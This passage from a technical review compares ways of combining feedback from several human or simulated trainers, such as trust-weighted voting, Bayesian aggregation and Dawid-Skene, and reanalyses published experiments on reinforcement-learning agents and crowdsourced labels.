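| 0.2 | 0.873 ± 0.008 | 0.861 ± 0.010 | 0.804 ± 0.024 | 0.786 ± 0.027 | 0.841 ± 0.005 | 0.842 ± 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.896 ± 0.015 | 0.886 ± 0.017 | 0.826 ± 0.033 | 0.805 ± 0.035 | 0.839 ± 0.007 | 0.843 ± 0.008 |
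| 0.4 | 0.901 ± 0.021 | 0.891 ± 0.026 | 0.827 ± 0.039 | 0.807 ± 0.042 | 0.833 ± 0.010 | 0.839 ± 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.897 ± 0.026 | 0.888 ± 0.030 | 0.819 ± 0.043 | 0.803 ± 0.047 | 0.826 ± 0.013 | 0.834 ± 0.014 |

The thesis lists a standard deviation of 0.8422 for voting with full steps at a spread of 0.1. This must be a copying error, because a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation that large, and the figure is identical to the mean in the cell below. The neighbouring cells suggest a true value of about 0.003.

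Voting beats Bayesian aggregation at every spread, whichever way the system learns trust. The lead is largest when the trainers are identical, at 8.6 percentage points with full steps, and falls to 3.1 points at a spread of 0.5. With cautious steps, it is less than one point at spreads of 0.4 and 0.5. The hybrid rule with cautious steps beats both voting and Bayesian aggregation at spreads of 0.2 and above, mostly because it does better in groups of mediocre trainers. At a spread of 0.3, it leads both by about ten points when the average accuracy is between 0.55 and 0.75, and the lead shrinks as the trainers improve.

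Caution improves basic Bayesian aggregation by one to two points at every spread but slightly harms basic voting from a spread of 0.2 upwards. This would be expected if the Bayesian rule suffers mainly from giving too much weight to early decisions. Voting makes this mistake less often, so smaller steps mostly slow its learning.

Results vary less between runs with voting than with either the hybrid rule or Bayesian aggregation. The standard deviation for Bayesian aggregation with full steps is about 13 times that for voting at zero spread, and about three and a half times at a spread of 0.5.

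The printed standard deviations also appear to understate how much single runs vary. With 1,000 questions and a decision accuracy near 83%, chance alone moves the result by about one percentage point from run to run, but the thesis gives 0.14 points for voting at zero spread. Guo probably averaged each repetition over the 50 means before calculating the standard deviation, which would make it about seven times smaller. If so, single runs of Bayesian aggregation with full steps vary by about 13 points at zero spread and 33 points at a spread of 0.5, compared with 1 point and 10 points for voting.

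Ordinary chance variation in votes would not produce a standard deviation as large as 33 points. The spread suggests that some runs are right nearly every time and others are wrong nearly every time. This happens when an early mistake inverts the system's trust values, as in the four-question example in the previous section. The starting deadlock at a base rate of 0.5 may also contribute.

### A small opening phase with a large effect

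Both the 2022 paper and the thesis measure decision accuracy over whole runs. With full steps, the weight of voting in the hybrid rule falls to one half after about 20 questions, which is only 2% of a run. Getting all of those questions right instead of half would raise average accuracy by one percentage point, yet the hybrid rule with full steps is 6.0 to 8.5 points more accurate than Bayesian aggregation.

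Most of that lead must therefore come from later questions. Voting probably gives the system mostly correct early decisions to grade its trainers against, so Bayesian aggregation has sensible trust values for the rest of the run. If so, the main benefit of voting during cold start is that it helps the system estimate how reliable each trainer is. The averages can't show whether voting also makes the early answers much better.

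Guo could have checked this by plotting decision accuracy against the question number, as the thesis does for the error in the trust values. With identical trainers, that error averages about 0.10 for voting with full steps and about 0.13 for both Bayesian versions, so voting also learns trust better in this case. When the spread is 0.2 or more, the hybrid rule with cautious steps has the smallest errors.

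Voting might be unnecessary if the Bayesian rule had a better starting point. No baseline starts every trainer at a trust of 0.7, for example. The results compare the hybrid rule with a Bayesian rule whose starting value is unclear and probably bad, so they provide little evidence of how much voting would add to a well-initialised one.

### Do the paper and the thesis disagree?

Guo and colleagues write that when the spread is greater than 0.2, the hybrid rule and Bayesian aggregation are more accurate on average than "the voting method". But in the thesis, trust-weighted voting is ahead of Bayesian aggregation at every spread. Both tests set up the simulated trainers and questions the same way. The thesis has ten times as many runs, which should make the averages more precise but not move them by several points.

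The two results probably concern different rules. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Guo and colleagues distinguish "weighted voting" from "the voting method", and there "the voting method" means simple majority vote. The thesis didn't test simple majority vote, but its expected accuracy can be calculated. The trainers who answer a question are a random sample, so each vote is right with a probability equal to the group's average accuracy. The spread affects that average only because accuracies are cut off at 0 and 1, which lowers it from 0.755 at zero spread to about 0.66 at a spread of 0.5.

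| Spread | Simple majority vote (calculated) | Bayesian, cautious | Trust-weighted voting, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.754 | 0.829 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.770 | 0.836 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.804 | 0.841 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.826 | 0.839 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.827 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.819 | 0.826 |

Bayesian aggregation overtakes simple majority vote between spreads of 0.2 and 0.3, which fits the 2022 statement well if that statement refers to majority vote. This is uncertain because the preceding sentence in the paper mentions "voting methods" in the plural. If the statement refers to trust-weighted voting, the thesis table contradicts it, and the table deserves more weight because it gives exact means from more runs.

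In the same calculation, trust-weighted voting does no better than a simple majority when all the trainers are equally good. At a spread of 0.5, it is about eight points better, because trainers who are always wrong end up with little trust and those who are always right end up with a lot. Trust therefore changes voting decisions when trainers differ enough. In these groups, trust can fall well below one half, so weak trainers lose the half-vote they would otherwise keep.

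### Three or more possible answers

Guo also tested questions with 2, 3, 5 and 10 possible answers. Voting still adds up the trust behind each answer. Bayesian aggregation divides a trainer's probability of being wrong equally among the answers the trainer didn't choose. With four possible answers, a trainer with a trust of 0.25 is therefore guessing, and their answer has no effect on the Bayesian result. The table shows results for five trainers per question and a spread of 0.3.

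| Possible answers | Hybrid, cautious | Bayesian, full | Voting, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.896 ± 0.014 | 0.807 ± 0.034 | 0.843 ± 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.856 ± 0.009 | 0.853 ± 0.010 | 0.813 ± 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.816 ± 0.006 | 0.817 ± 0.006 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.784 ± 0.005 | 0.786 ± 0.005 | 0.777 ± 0.005 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the trainers' average accuracy starts just above random guessing, which is less accurate when there are more possible answers. With two answers, Bayesian aggregation trails voting by 3.6 points, and its results vary almost five times as much. With three answers, it leads voting by about four points, its results vary only slightly more, and the hybrid rule's advantage over Bayesian aggregation almost disappears.

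This is good evidence that inversion causes most of the Bayesian rule's instability on yes-or-no questions. With three possible answers, distrusting the trainers who chose A doesn't tell the system whether B or C is right. Guo adds that wrong answers scatter over several options and seldom outnumber the right one, but warns that real mistakes often concentrate on one tempting answer, which would weaken this protection.

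Voting can beat Bayesian aggregation when questions have more than two possible answers. With three possible answers, 15 trainers per question and cautious steps, voting scores 0.912 and Bayesian aggregation 0.874. The cautious step helps the Bayesian rule on yes-or-no questions but harms it here, so smaller steps aren't always safer.

### Classifiers as trainers

In another test, the 50 trainers are machine-learning classifiers that identify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images. Guo deliberately made some of them unreliable. In the weaker group, 21 classifiers report their actual prediction, 15 pick an answer at random, and 14 report a random answer other than their prediction. When the task is to tell two digits apart, those 14 always report the digit they didn't predict, so they are usually wrong.

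The two-digit results with five answers per question are the clearest sign of inversion in the thesis. Bayesian aggregation with full steps averaged a decision accuracy of 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.408. The largest standard deviation possible for results between 0 and 1 with that average is 0.482, so the runs must be close to the two extremes. If each run ended either the right way round or fully inverted, these figures would mean that 65% of runs were right on 93% of the questions and the other 35% on only 7%. Voting with full steps averaged 0.746 with a standard deviation of 0.052, so few of its runs can have been inverted.

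Starting with voting makes inversion rarer but doesn't prevent it. With 15 answers per question and cautious steps, the hybrid rule and voting both average 0.922, but their standard deviations are 0.194 and 0.027, respectively. The same calculation suggests that about one hybrid run in twenty is inverted. A designer who can train an agent only once might reasonably prefer voting here.

With three digits, the ranking of the methods changes as it does for simulated trainers. In the weaker group with five answers per question, Bayesian aggregation with full steps scores 0.844 and voting scores 0.777. With ten digits, the gap is half a point. Some images are hard for all the classifiers, so their mistakes aren't fully independent. Guo attributes the hybrid rule's smaller advantage on real images to this. But 29 of the 50 trainers are artificially bad, so the test is still closer to a simulation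 than to data from real annotators.

### Dawid-Skene against a capped vote

So far the Bayesian rule has updated trust one decision at a time. In the short paper, Guo rejects the main alternative, estimating all answers and accuracies together, because with a small dataset the estimates can be far off and mislead later decisions. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) shows how well that alternative works with more data. It compares three ways of combining simulated yes-or-no judgements about whether a product belongs in a category, such as whether "icing sugar" counts as granulated sugar.

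The simulation has 1,500 products and 12 annotators. Five annotators are experts with accuracies between 0.85 and 0.97, five are mediocre at 0.58 to 0.72, and two are harmful at 0.35 to 0.50. Each product gets three, five or seven votes, which are combined by simple majority vote, the Dawid-Skene model, or a weighted vote that a production system for price statistics has used. Under the weighted rule, every annotator starts with a weight of 1. The weight rises by 0.1 when the annotator agrees with the combined answer, falls by 0.1 otherwise, and stays between 0 and 2.

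| Votes per product | Simple majority | Capped weighted vote | Dawid-Skene | Median final weight of harmful annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.882 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.881 | 0.944 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.910 | 0.932 | 0.970 | 0.4 |

Dawid-Skene beats simple majority by six to seven points, while the capped vote gives the same results as simple majority with three votes per product. The cap explains most of this. If an annotator agrees with the combined answer more than half the time, their weight rises to the cap of 2 and stays near it. At 70% agreement, reaching the cap takes about 25 votes. The median final weight is 2.0 for both experts and mediocre annotators, so the weights no longer distinguish the two groups.

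Even the harmful annotators gain weight when there are only three votes, because each annotator's own vote makes up a third of the result used to score them. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.425 is on the winning side in about 65% of three-person votes, 56% of five-person votes and 51% of seven-person votes. The capped rule is therefore least useful when feedback is sparse, since the weights start to separate good annotators from bad ones only when there are enough votes that weighting matters less.

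Like trust-weighted voting, the capped rule adds up positive weights, but the two rules differ. With full steps, Guo's trust value settles at the trainer's rate of agreement, so a trainer at 70% and one at 95% keep different weights. The capped vote's poor result is therefore mainly a warning about its update, and only partly about adding up trust. Beskorovainyi recommends Dawid-Skene, or at least log-odds weights that don't reach a ceiling.

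Dawid-Skene uses all the votes at once, while the capped rule processes them one at a time, which could make the comparison unfair. Beskorovainyi ran the capped rule for up to twenty passes over the same data, and its accuracy changed by at most 0.11 percentage points. More passes don't help weights that have already reached the cap. The order of the votes is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but this result doesn't show how Dawid-Skene would perform on the first fifty products. Even with three votes per product, Dawid-Skene has 375 answers from each annotator, so Guo's objection about small datasets remains untested.

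The size of Dawid-Skene's lead depends on the mix of annotators. When mediocre annotators replace the two harmful ones, its lead over both other rules shrinks to 3.0–3.5 points, and the capped vote matches simple majority for any number of votes. When annotators miss members of a category more often than they wrongly admit non-members, its lead over simple majority grows to 8.7–10.8 points. Dawid-Skene benefits here from estimating a separate error rate for each kind of mistake.

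Better labels also produced better classifiers, though the benefit depended on the model. Beskorovainyi trained two classifiers on the combined labels and scored them with F₁, a measure that falls when a classifier misses members of a category or admits wrong ones. With three votes per product, a classifier that reads short sequences of letters scored 0.956 after training on labels from either vote, 0.973 with labels from Dawid-Skene, and 0.997 with perfect labels. A simpler classifier that only checks which words are present scored 0.952 with all three rules, even though its training labels improved by seven points, and 0.966 with perfect labels.

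## Agents trained on the combined reward

A wrong reward does more damage than a wrong answer in a list of questions, where one error doesn't affect the next question. The reward changes the agent's policy, which determines the states it visits next, and it may receive the same wrong reward again there. The four groups discussed here trained agents on advice from more than one source. None compared trust-weighted voting with Bayesian aggregation on the same agent, but their experiments show what happens to an agent when trust is wrong and what can correct it.

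### How one stored reward can trap an agent

To save the trainers' time, Guo and colleagues have the system record their answers for each state-action pair (one action in one state). When the agent repeats that action in that state, the system can reuse the recorded reward instead of asking the trainers again. If the recorded reward is wrong, the agent receives the wrong reward each time it repeats the action in that state.

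Suppose the best route to a goal runs from square A to square B and onwards. The trainers correctly approve the move from A to B, but mistakenly approve the move back too. If each "good" is worth 1 point, the agent earns a point per step by going back and forth. With a discount factor of 0.9, which makes each reward worth 10% less than the one before it, doing this forever is worth 10 points. Walking from A to a goal five steps away is worth only 4.1, because the points stop when the agent arrives, so one wrong reward is enough to teach the agent not to finish.

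Asking the trainers for new answers at every step would break this loop. If the combined reward was right 84% of the time, the correct move would average a reward of 0.68 and the move back would average −0.68, so the loop's total would average about zero. With stored rewards and the same accuracy, a grid of 100 squares with four moves each would contain about 64 permanently wrong rewards, and about half the squares would have at least one.

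Inconsistent feedback also causes problems when there is only one trainer. The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes a 2011 experiment in which a trainer gave an agent a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. The agent learned useful policies from consistent feedback, but the policies got worse as the feedback became less consistent.

### Asking again when the votes are split

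Guo and colleagues try to catch wrong rewards with a review rule. When the agent returns to a recorded state-action pair, the system recombines the old votes using its current trust values, which can correct the reward without new votes. The system then calculates the gap *i* between the probabilities of "good" and "bad", and asks the trainers again with probability 1 − *i*. It combines any new votes with the old ones.

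The table shows how often the system would ask again after one round of votes from five trainers, if each has an accuracy and a trust of 0.7.

| Vote | Share of questions | Majority is wrong | Chance of review, Bayesian aggregation | Chance of review, trust-weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 7% | 15% | 40% |
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 30% | 60% | 80% |

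About four in five wrong decisions come from 3-to-2 votes, so reviewing split votes is a good use of the trainers' time. When trust is accurate, the chance of review under Bayesian aggregation is always twice the chance that the decision is wrong. Voting would trigger more reviews overall but would never recheck a unanimous mistake.

Voting has an advantage when trainers' trust scores are too high. If every trainer has a trust of 0.9 but an accuracy of 0.6, a 3-to-2 decision is wrong 40% of the time. Bayesian aggregation would send such a decision to review only 20% of the time, while voting would do so 80% of the time, because the vote share doesn't depend on the general level of trust.

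### The grid-world experiment of 2022

Guo and colleagues tested the review rule on an agent that had to cross a 10 by 10 grid to a goal without stepping off a cliff. The agent learned with SARSA, a standard algorithm that updates the value of an action from the reward it brings and the value of the action the agent takes next. Five simulated trainers answered every query. They based their answers on the values learned by a fully trained agent and made errors at a set rate. Their average accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 1, with a spread of 0.2.

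Each run lasted up to 500 episodes of at most 200 moves and stopped early if the agent found the best solution. Without errors, about 150 episodes are enough. Guo and colleagues ran every setting 100 times with three versions of the system:

| Version | When it asks the trainers | Number of queries | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Once per state-action pair | Lowest | Most; almost twice as many as with review when average accuracy is below 0.8 |
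| Review | Again with probability 1 − *i* | Slightly more than without review | Between the other two |
| Unlimited | After every action | About ten times as many as the others | Fewest |

The review version came closest to the best policy when the trainers' average accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.9. Outside that range, all three versions did about equally well. Of 100 statistical comparisons between the review version and the other two, 38 showed a significant difference, so the benefit is clear in only some settings. At an average accuracy of 0.7, the agent with five trainers scored about 90% for closeness to the best solution, compared with about 70% for an agent with a single trainer.

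Unlimited queries got the agent out of loops fastest, but they didn't produce the best policy. Guo and colleagues explain that asking indiscriminately can replace a correct reward with a wrong one, and that accuracy stays the same however often the system asks. With review, votes on a doubtful pair accumulate, so its reward should become more reliable.

The simulation probably makes review look better than it would be with real people. The same five simulated trainers answer again, and their errors can change from one query to the next. A real person who misunderstands a position is likely to give the same wrong answer twice, and Bayesian aggregation would then count one misunderstanding as two pieces of evidence.

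All three versions use the hybrid rule, which moves from voting to Bayesian aggregation as evidence accumulates. No version uses either method alone, so the experiment can't show which one trains a better agent. The cold start is also very short. Every trainer answers every query, so if each answer counts in full, the weight of voting falls to 10% after 18 queries. If each answer counts as half, this takes 36 queries, and the agent can make that many moves in its first episode.

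### Feedback as evidence about the best action

Bayesian aggregation doesn't have to produce a reward. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, introduced Advise, an algorithm that treats "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action, and let C be the trainer's accuracy. If several actions could be optimal in the same state, the probability that this one is optimal is

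$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

This is Bayesian aggregation applied to repeated votes from one trainer. In the experiments, Griffith and colleagues assume that each state has only one best action, so approval of one action also counts against the others. The agent multiplies the resulting probabilities by those from its own experience. For example, if its experience gives right a probability of 0.7 and left 0.3, and a trainer with an accuracy of 0.8 approves going left once, the products are 0.14 for right and 0.24 for left. Dividing each by their sum gives left a probability of 63%.

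Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that convert each label into a number of points. They used small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, a simulated trainer and 500 runs per method. A score above 0 means the agent did better than it would have without feedback. In Pac-Man with perfect and constant feedback, Advise scored 0.77 and the other methods scored between 0.34 and 0.58.

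In the Pac-Man case with reduced consistency, where feedback is right only 55% of the time, Advise scored −0.01, about the same as learning without help. Adding the points to the environment's reward scored −0.47, and a method that sometimes hands control to the trainer's preferred action scored −2.87. (The printed table lists the settings for this case as rare but perfect feedback, but its heading and the discussion both describe inconsistent feedback, so the settings are probably swapped.)

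This result favours Bayesian weights when accuracy is known. At an accuracy of 0.55, a label's odds of being correct are only 1.2 to 1, so it has little effect on Advise. The point-based methods kept the settings that had worked best with perfect feedback, and in Pac-Man a label was worth up to 100 points, compared with 10 for a food pellet. But Advise received the trainer's true accuracy in advance, which no system has during cold start. It also scored lower than one point-based method in Pac-Man, 0.13 against 0.25, when half of the actions were labelled and accuracy was 0.8.

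Cederborg and colleagues validated Advise with human trainers in 2015, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019).

### Eight trainers and a fixed guess of 0.8

Yamagata and colleagues extended Advise to several trainers whose accuracies the system doesn't know. They tested it in Pac-Man on a 5 by 5 grid with eight simulated trainers, whose accuracies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and who each commented on 20% of the agent's actions. Averaged over 200 runs of 2,000 episodes, the estimated accuracies moved towards the true values. The agent also learned faster than one without feedback.

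The less successful agent that assumed an accuracy of 0.8 for every trainer gave all labels the same weight, so an unweighted vote decided the direction of the advice. This agent is the closest the experiment has to a voting baseline. The choice of aggregation method can make a large difference in such a varied group. If the eight trainers' accuracies are evenly spaced and known to the system, each trainer gives one yes-or-no judgement, and a coin toss breaks ties, the calculated accuracy is 62% for simple majority vote, 82% for trust-weighted voting, and 94% for Bayesian aggregation. Much of the Bayesian lead comes from reversing the votes of trainers whose accuracy is below 0.5.

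Yamagata and colleagues also trained agents with one trainer at a time. When the system estimated the trainer's accuracy, trainers with accuracies of 0.2 and 0.8 were about equally helpful. When the system instead assumed a fixed accuracy of 0.8, the agent's performance dropped severely if that value was wrong.

The harm is severe because Advise multiplies the odds with every label. At an assumed accuracy of 0.8, each extra "right" makes an action four times as probable relative to the others. If the trainer is guessing, 100 labels on the same action will typically leave a surplus of about ten in one direction. The system would then favour or reject that action at odds of about a million to one, based only on noise. More feedback makes this worse because the random surplus tends to grow.

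### Environment reward as outside evidence

Votes alone can't distinguish a good crowd from its mirror image, but an agent that also receives rewards from the environment has another source of information. Suppose a trainer has called an action "right" *h*⁺ times and "wrong" *h*⁻ times. If P is the probability that the action really is the best, Yamagata and colleagues estimate the trainer's accuracy on it as

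$$C = \frac{P\,h^{+} + (1-P)\,h^{-}}{h^{+}+h^{-}}$$

The system computes P by combining the labels with the agent's own policy, which reflects the values the agent has learned from environment rewards. It repeats the calculation several times and then averages the results over the state-action pairs the agent visits. In the first round, trust is 0.5, so the labels have no effect and P depends only on the agent's experience.

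Suppose a trainer has approved an action four times and rejected it once. If the agent's experience gives the action a 90% chance of being the best, the trainer's estimated accuracy is 0.74. If it gives only a 10% chance, the estimate is 0.26. The labels are the same in both cases, so the environment's rewards determine whether the system follows or reverses them. The trainers' labels don't enter the value estimates directly, but they affect which states the agent visits.

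Early in training, this check is weak and can mislead. An untrained agent with four possible actions gives each a 25% probability of being the best. The trainer with four approvals and one rejection then gets an estimated accuracy of 0.35, and further rounds push it lower. The system would start reversing this trainer's votes merely because most actions aren't the best one.

To limit this problem, Yamagata and colleagues weight each estimate by the total size of the agent's value estimates in that state, multiplied by the number of labels there. The values start at zero, so the first estimates count for much less than later ones. Until the agent learns something from the environment, trust stays at its starting value of 0.5 and the trainers have no influence. The system stores their labels and can use them once it has better trust values.

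This solution makes the agent learn alone when it needs help most. Pac-Man shortens that period by giving points for food and subtracting one point for every time step. In a task that gives a reward only at the goal, the agent's values could stay at zero for a long time. Large values also may not be accurate, since an agent that keeps losing 500 points to a ghost will have large negative ones. Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the weighting could be improved.

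### Bayesian weights on added advice

An earlier method uses Bayes' rule to learn trust but combines the advice by addition. In *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts*, Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2018) gave an agent five sources of advice, each a potential function Φ that rates how promising every state is. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the environment's reward plus a bonus of γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the discount factor.

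Bonuses of this form can't create the loop described earlier. With γ = 1, as in the grid-world test by Gimelfarb and colleagues, moving back from B to A exactly cancels the bonus for moving from A to B. Bad advice can slow the agent down, but it doesn't change the best policy.

The system uses a weighted average of the five ratings. After each episode, it gradually increases the weights of experts whose ratings were close to the total reward the agent collected from a state onwards. Suppose two experts start with equal weights and a weak prior, and the agent's experience fits one expert's rating five times as well as the other's. If exactly one expert had to be right, Bayes' rule would raise the better expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.83. The method of Gimelfarb and colleagues raises it only to 0.61, because it assumes that a mixture of experts may be best.

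The tests used a 5 by 5 grid with subgoals and CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. In the grid, the experts were the true value function, a good approximation of it, a constant zero, random numbers, and the true values with their signs reversed. The system put most of its weight on the true value function and achieved near-optimal performance with all three learning algorithms. The weights can't be negative, so the system can ignore the reversed expert but can't flip its signs back to use its advice. The experiment compares the combination only with each expert alone, not with an equal-weight average, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from learning trust.

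### Preferences from hostile experts

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study agents that learn from comparisons. An expert sees two stretches of behaviour and says which is better, and a neural network R learns to give the preferred one a higher reward. The probability that expert *k* prefers stretch *x* to stretch *y* is

$$P_k(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k\,[R(x)-R(y)]}}$$

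Here trust, written α, runs from −1 to 1. The system accepts an expert's answers when α is positive, ignores them when it is zero, and reverses them when it is negative. Training fits the reward network and the trust values to the experts' answers at the same time. This is close to Bayesian aggregation because it multiplies the probabilities of the answers, but it searches for the single best fit instead of updating a prior.

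As with plain votes, the answers fit a reversed reward equally well if all the trust values are reversed too. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this through the starting values. Every expert starts with a raw trust of 0.01, which the system divides by the largest value, so everyone has a trust of 1. The reward network initially gives every stretch a reward of zero. All experts therefore have equal influence in the first step, and the majority decides the direction of the reward.

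The starting values were tested in simulations without an agent, with 200 runs for each group. The table shows how often the learned reward was in the correct direction.

| Group of four experts | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts with large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

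A reward that starts at random values favours some experts before anyone has given an answer, and training reinforces this arbitrary preference. Starting the reward at zero lets the majority decide, which helps only if most experts are reliable. In a larger test with ten experts, the reward pointed the right way in about 99% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, and in about half of runs when their numbers were equal.

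Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots on preferences from four experts, one of whom always preferred the worse behaviour. They compared their method with PEBBLE, which treats all experts equally, and with RIME and MCP, which are designed to handle individual wrong answers. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target, their agent succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. RIME succeeded roughly half as often as their method, while PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. On a running task, their agent scored about 800 and the best rival scored 570. The gaps were smaller when the fourth expert guessed instead of always choosing the worse behaviour.

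An adversarial expert can be more useful than one who guesses, provided that the system identifies the adversary and reverses their answers. In a walking task with two reliable experts, two guessers and one adversary, the agent scored 533 after 500 comparisons. It scored 263 when a third guesser replaced the adversary. The difference disappeared by 3,000 comparisons, and each result comes from only five runs. The adversary must also be consistent. In the simulations without an agent, an expert who reversed half of their answers at random ended up with trust near zero.

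The experiments don't include a voting baseline. Each expert judges different pairs of behaviour, so no question gets more than one vote. PEBBLE, which weights experts equally, is the nearest substitute, but it doesn't test trust-weighted voting. Hosseini and colleagues also tested a Dawid-Skene version, which learns the probability that each expert reports the better option. On the walking task with two guessers and one adversary, its score levelled off at about 850 and fell to roughly 700 late in training, while the signed-trust method held at about 950.

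## Labels and preferences from real annotators

The trainers in the previous experiments were programs with fixed error rates. Real annotators find some questions harder than others, answer very unequal numbers of them, and may disagree because they want different things. Studies of real annotators mostly compare simple majority vote with the Dawid-Skene model or a related model, and they rarely include a vote weighted by trust alone. Simple majority vote is a reasonable substitute for trust-weighted voting when annotators are about equally good, because weighting by trust then seldom changes the result.

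### Why simple majority is hard to beat

*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) reports that on many real crowdsourced datasets, simple majority vote beats most models that estimate each annotator's reliability, and the best earlier model is only slightly better than majority vote. The paper attributes this to real datasets usually having five or more labels per item and to most workers doing good work. The models beat simple baselines only when items had about three labels each or when workers were unreliable.

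*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025), a theoretical paper, studies when simple majority is guaranteed to give the same answer as the best possible rule, assuming that all workers share the same error rates. In the simplest case, every worker has accuracy *p* and an odd number of them answer. The closest possible vote then has a margin of one, which gives odds of *p* to 1 − *p*. Simple majority is optimal as long as those odds outweigh the prior odds, which is true whenever the share of "yes" questions lies between 1 − *p* and *p*.

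Real datasets can fall outside this range. In one public dataset, 176 crowd workers judged whether two product listings describe the same product. Each pair got three answers, the workers' average accuracy was 79%, and only about one pair in eight matched. If every worker has that average accuracy and errs independently, a pair with two votes for "same" and one for "different" has only a 35% chance of matching, but simple majority voting labels it "same". Majority voting would be right on 88.6% of pairs, barely better than the 87.5% from always answering "different". Bayesian aggregation with the correct prior would be right on 92.9%, even while treating all workers alike.

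Trust-weighted voting can't make this correction because its formula has no prior. With the correction, however, Bayesian aggregation would recognise a match only when all three workers vote for it, and would miss half of the matching pairs. The rule with the higher decision accuracy could easily be the worse choice in a system that needs to catch rare dangerous actions.

### Questions of different difficulty

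Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, compared ways of inferring labels on six crowdsourced datasets with known answers. Their own candidates come from item response theory, the statistics of exams, which estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version, an annotator with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

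$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

The log-odds of this probability are θ − β, so a vote's weight under Bayesian aggregation is the annotator's ability minus the question's difficulty. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cleo have abilities of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, their accuracies on a question of difficulty 0 are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

| Difficulty | Ana's accuracy | Ben's and Cleo's accuracy | Ana's weight | Ben's and Cleo's weight (each) |
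|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 4.20 | 2.41 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 1 (hard) | 0.77 | 0.36 | 1.20 | −0.59 |

On the easy question, Ben and Cleo together outweigh Ana, so Bayesian aggregation agrees with the majority. On the other two questions, it chooses Ana's answer. A system with one trust value per person would choose her answer every time, including on easy questions where she has probably made a careless mistake.

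Not every model of difficulty has this effect. GLAD, an older method that Wullschleger and colleagues use as a baseline, multiplies every annotator's weight by the same number for a given question. On a yes-or-no question with equal priors, this changes the system's confidence in its answer but never the answer.

The item response models inferred labels more stably than most of the alternatives, but the best method varied by dataset. On most of the datasets, the abilities and difficulties estimated without an answer key correlated strongly with those estimated with one. This is encouraging for learning trust without ground truth, but the estimates were harder to recover in models with more parameters. The method also starts from the majority vote, and the simpler models have the mirror-image problem described earlier, so a good starting point is still necessary.

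Wullschleger and colleagues then used the crowd's labels to train classifiers. Several methods that model individual annotators beat a majority-vote baseline on F₁, but none significantly improved both F₁ and calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies). The methods with the best F₁ tended to be badly calibrated. If an agent's reward depended on the size of the probability, that error would carry over into the reward.

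### How many labels a question gets

The number of labels per question limits how much estimating reliability can help. This argument is familiar from weak supervision, where most labels come from programmed rules instead of people. In the *Snorkel* system (2017), users write "labeling functions" based on what they know about a subject, and the software handles noise and conflicts in the resulting labels. A labeling function might mark every email containing a certain phrase as spam and leave the others unlabeled.

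When a question has only one label, any rule that doesn't reverse votes returns that label. With very many labels, a simple majority is nearly always right if the annotators are better than chance on average and err independently. Knowing who is reliable therefore helps most when the number of labels is between these extremes. The table shows this for a pool in which half of the annotators have an accuracy of 0.9 and half 0.6, everyone's accuracy is known, and a coin toss breaks ties.

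| Labels per question | Simple majority | Trust-weighted voting | Bayesian aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| 7 | 92.9% | 94.2% | 96.6% |

With 15 labels, simple majority is right 98.3% of the time, so no other rule can gain more than 1.7 percentage points. With three labels, trust-weighted voting gains nothing from knowing the annotators' accuracies, and with seven it achieves only about a third of the available gain.

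This argument applies only partly to people. A programmed rule gives the same answer every time and can label a million items in an afternoon, so it builds a long record almost immediately. Two rules may also share a keyword and make the same mistakes. People tire and change their minds, and many leave after a few questions.

"Sparse feedback" can therefore mean two things that favour opposite rules. Having only three to seven labels per question favours estimating each person's reliability. This fits Beskorovainyi's simulation and the finding in *Truth Inference at Scale* that models do better at about three labels. Having few past answers per person favours simple voting, because the reliability estimates are mostly noise.

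Published comparisons hardly ever separate having few answers per item from having few answers per worker. The product pairs have only three answers each, but the average worker gave 142, and a model that sees the whole dataset can use all of them to judge the first pair. Such a result is weak evidence about how an agent would do with only its first three answers. The average is also misleading because, in public crowdsourcing datasets, a few workers typically do much of the work and most answer too few questions to ever get past cold start.

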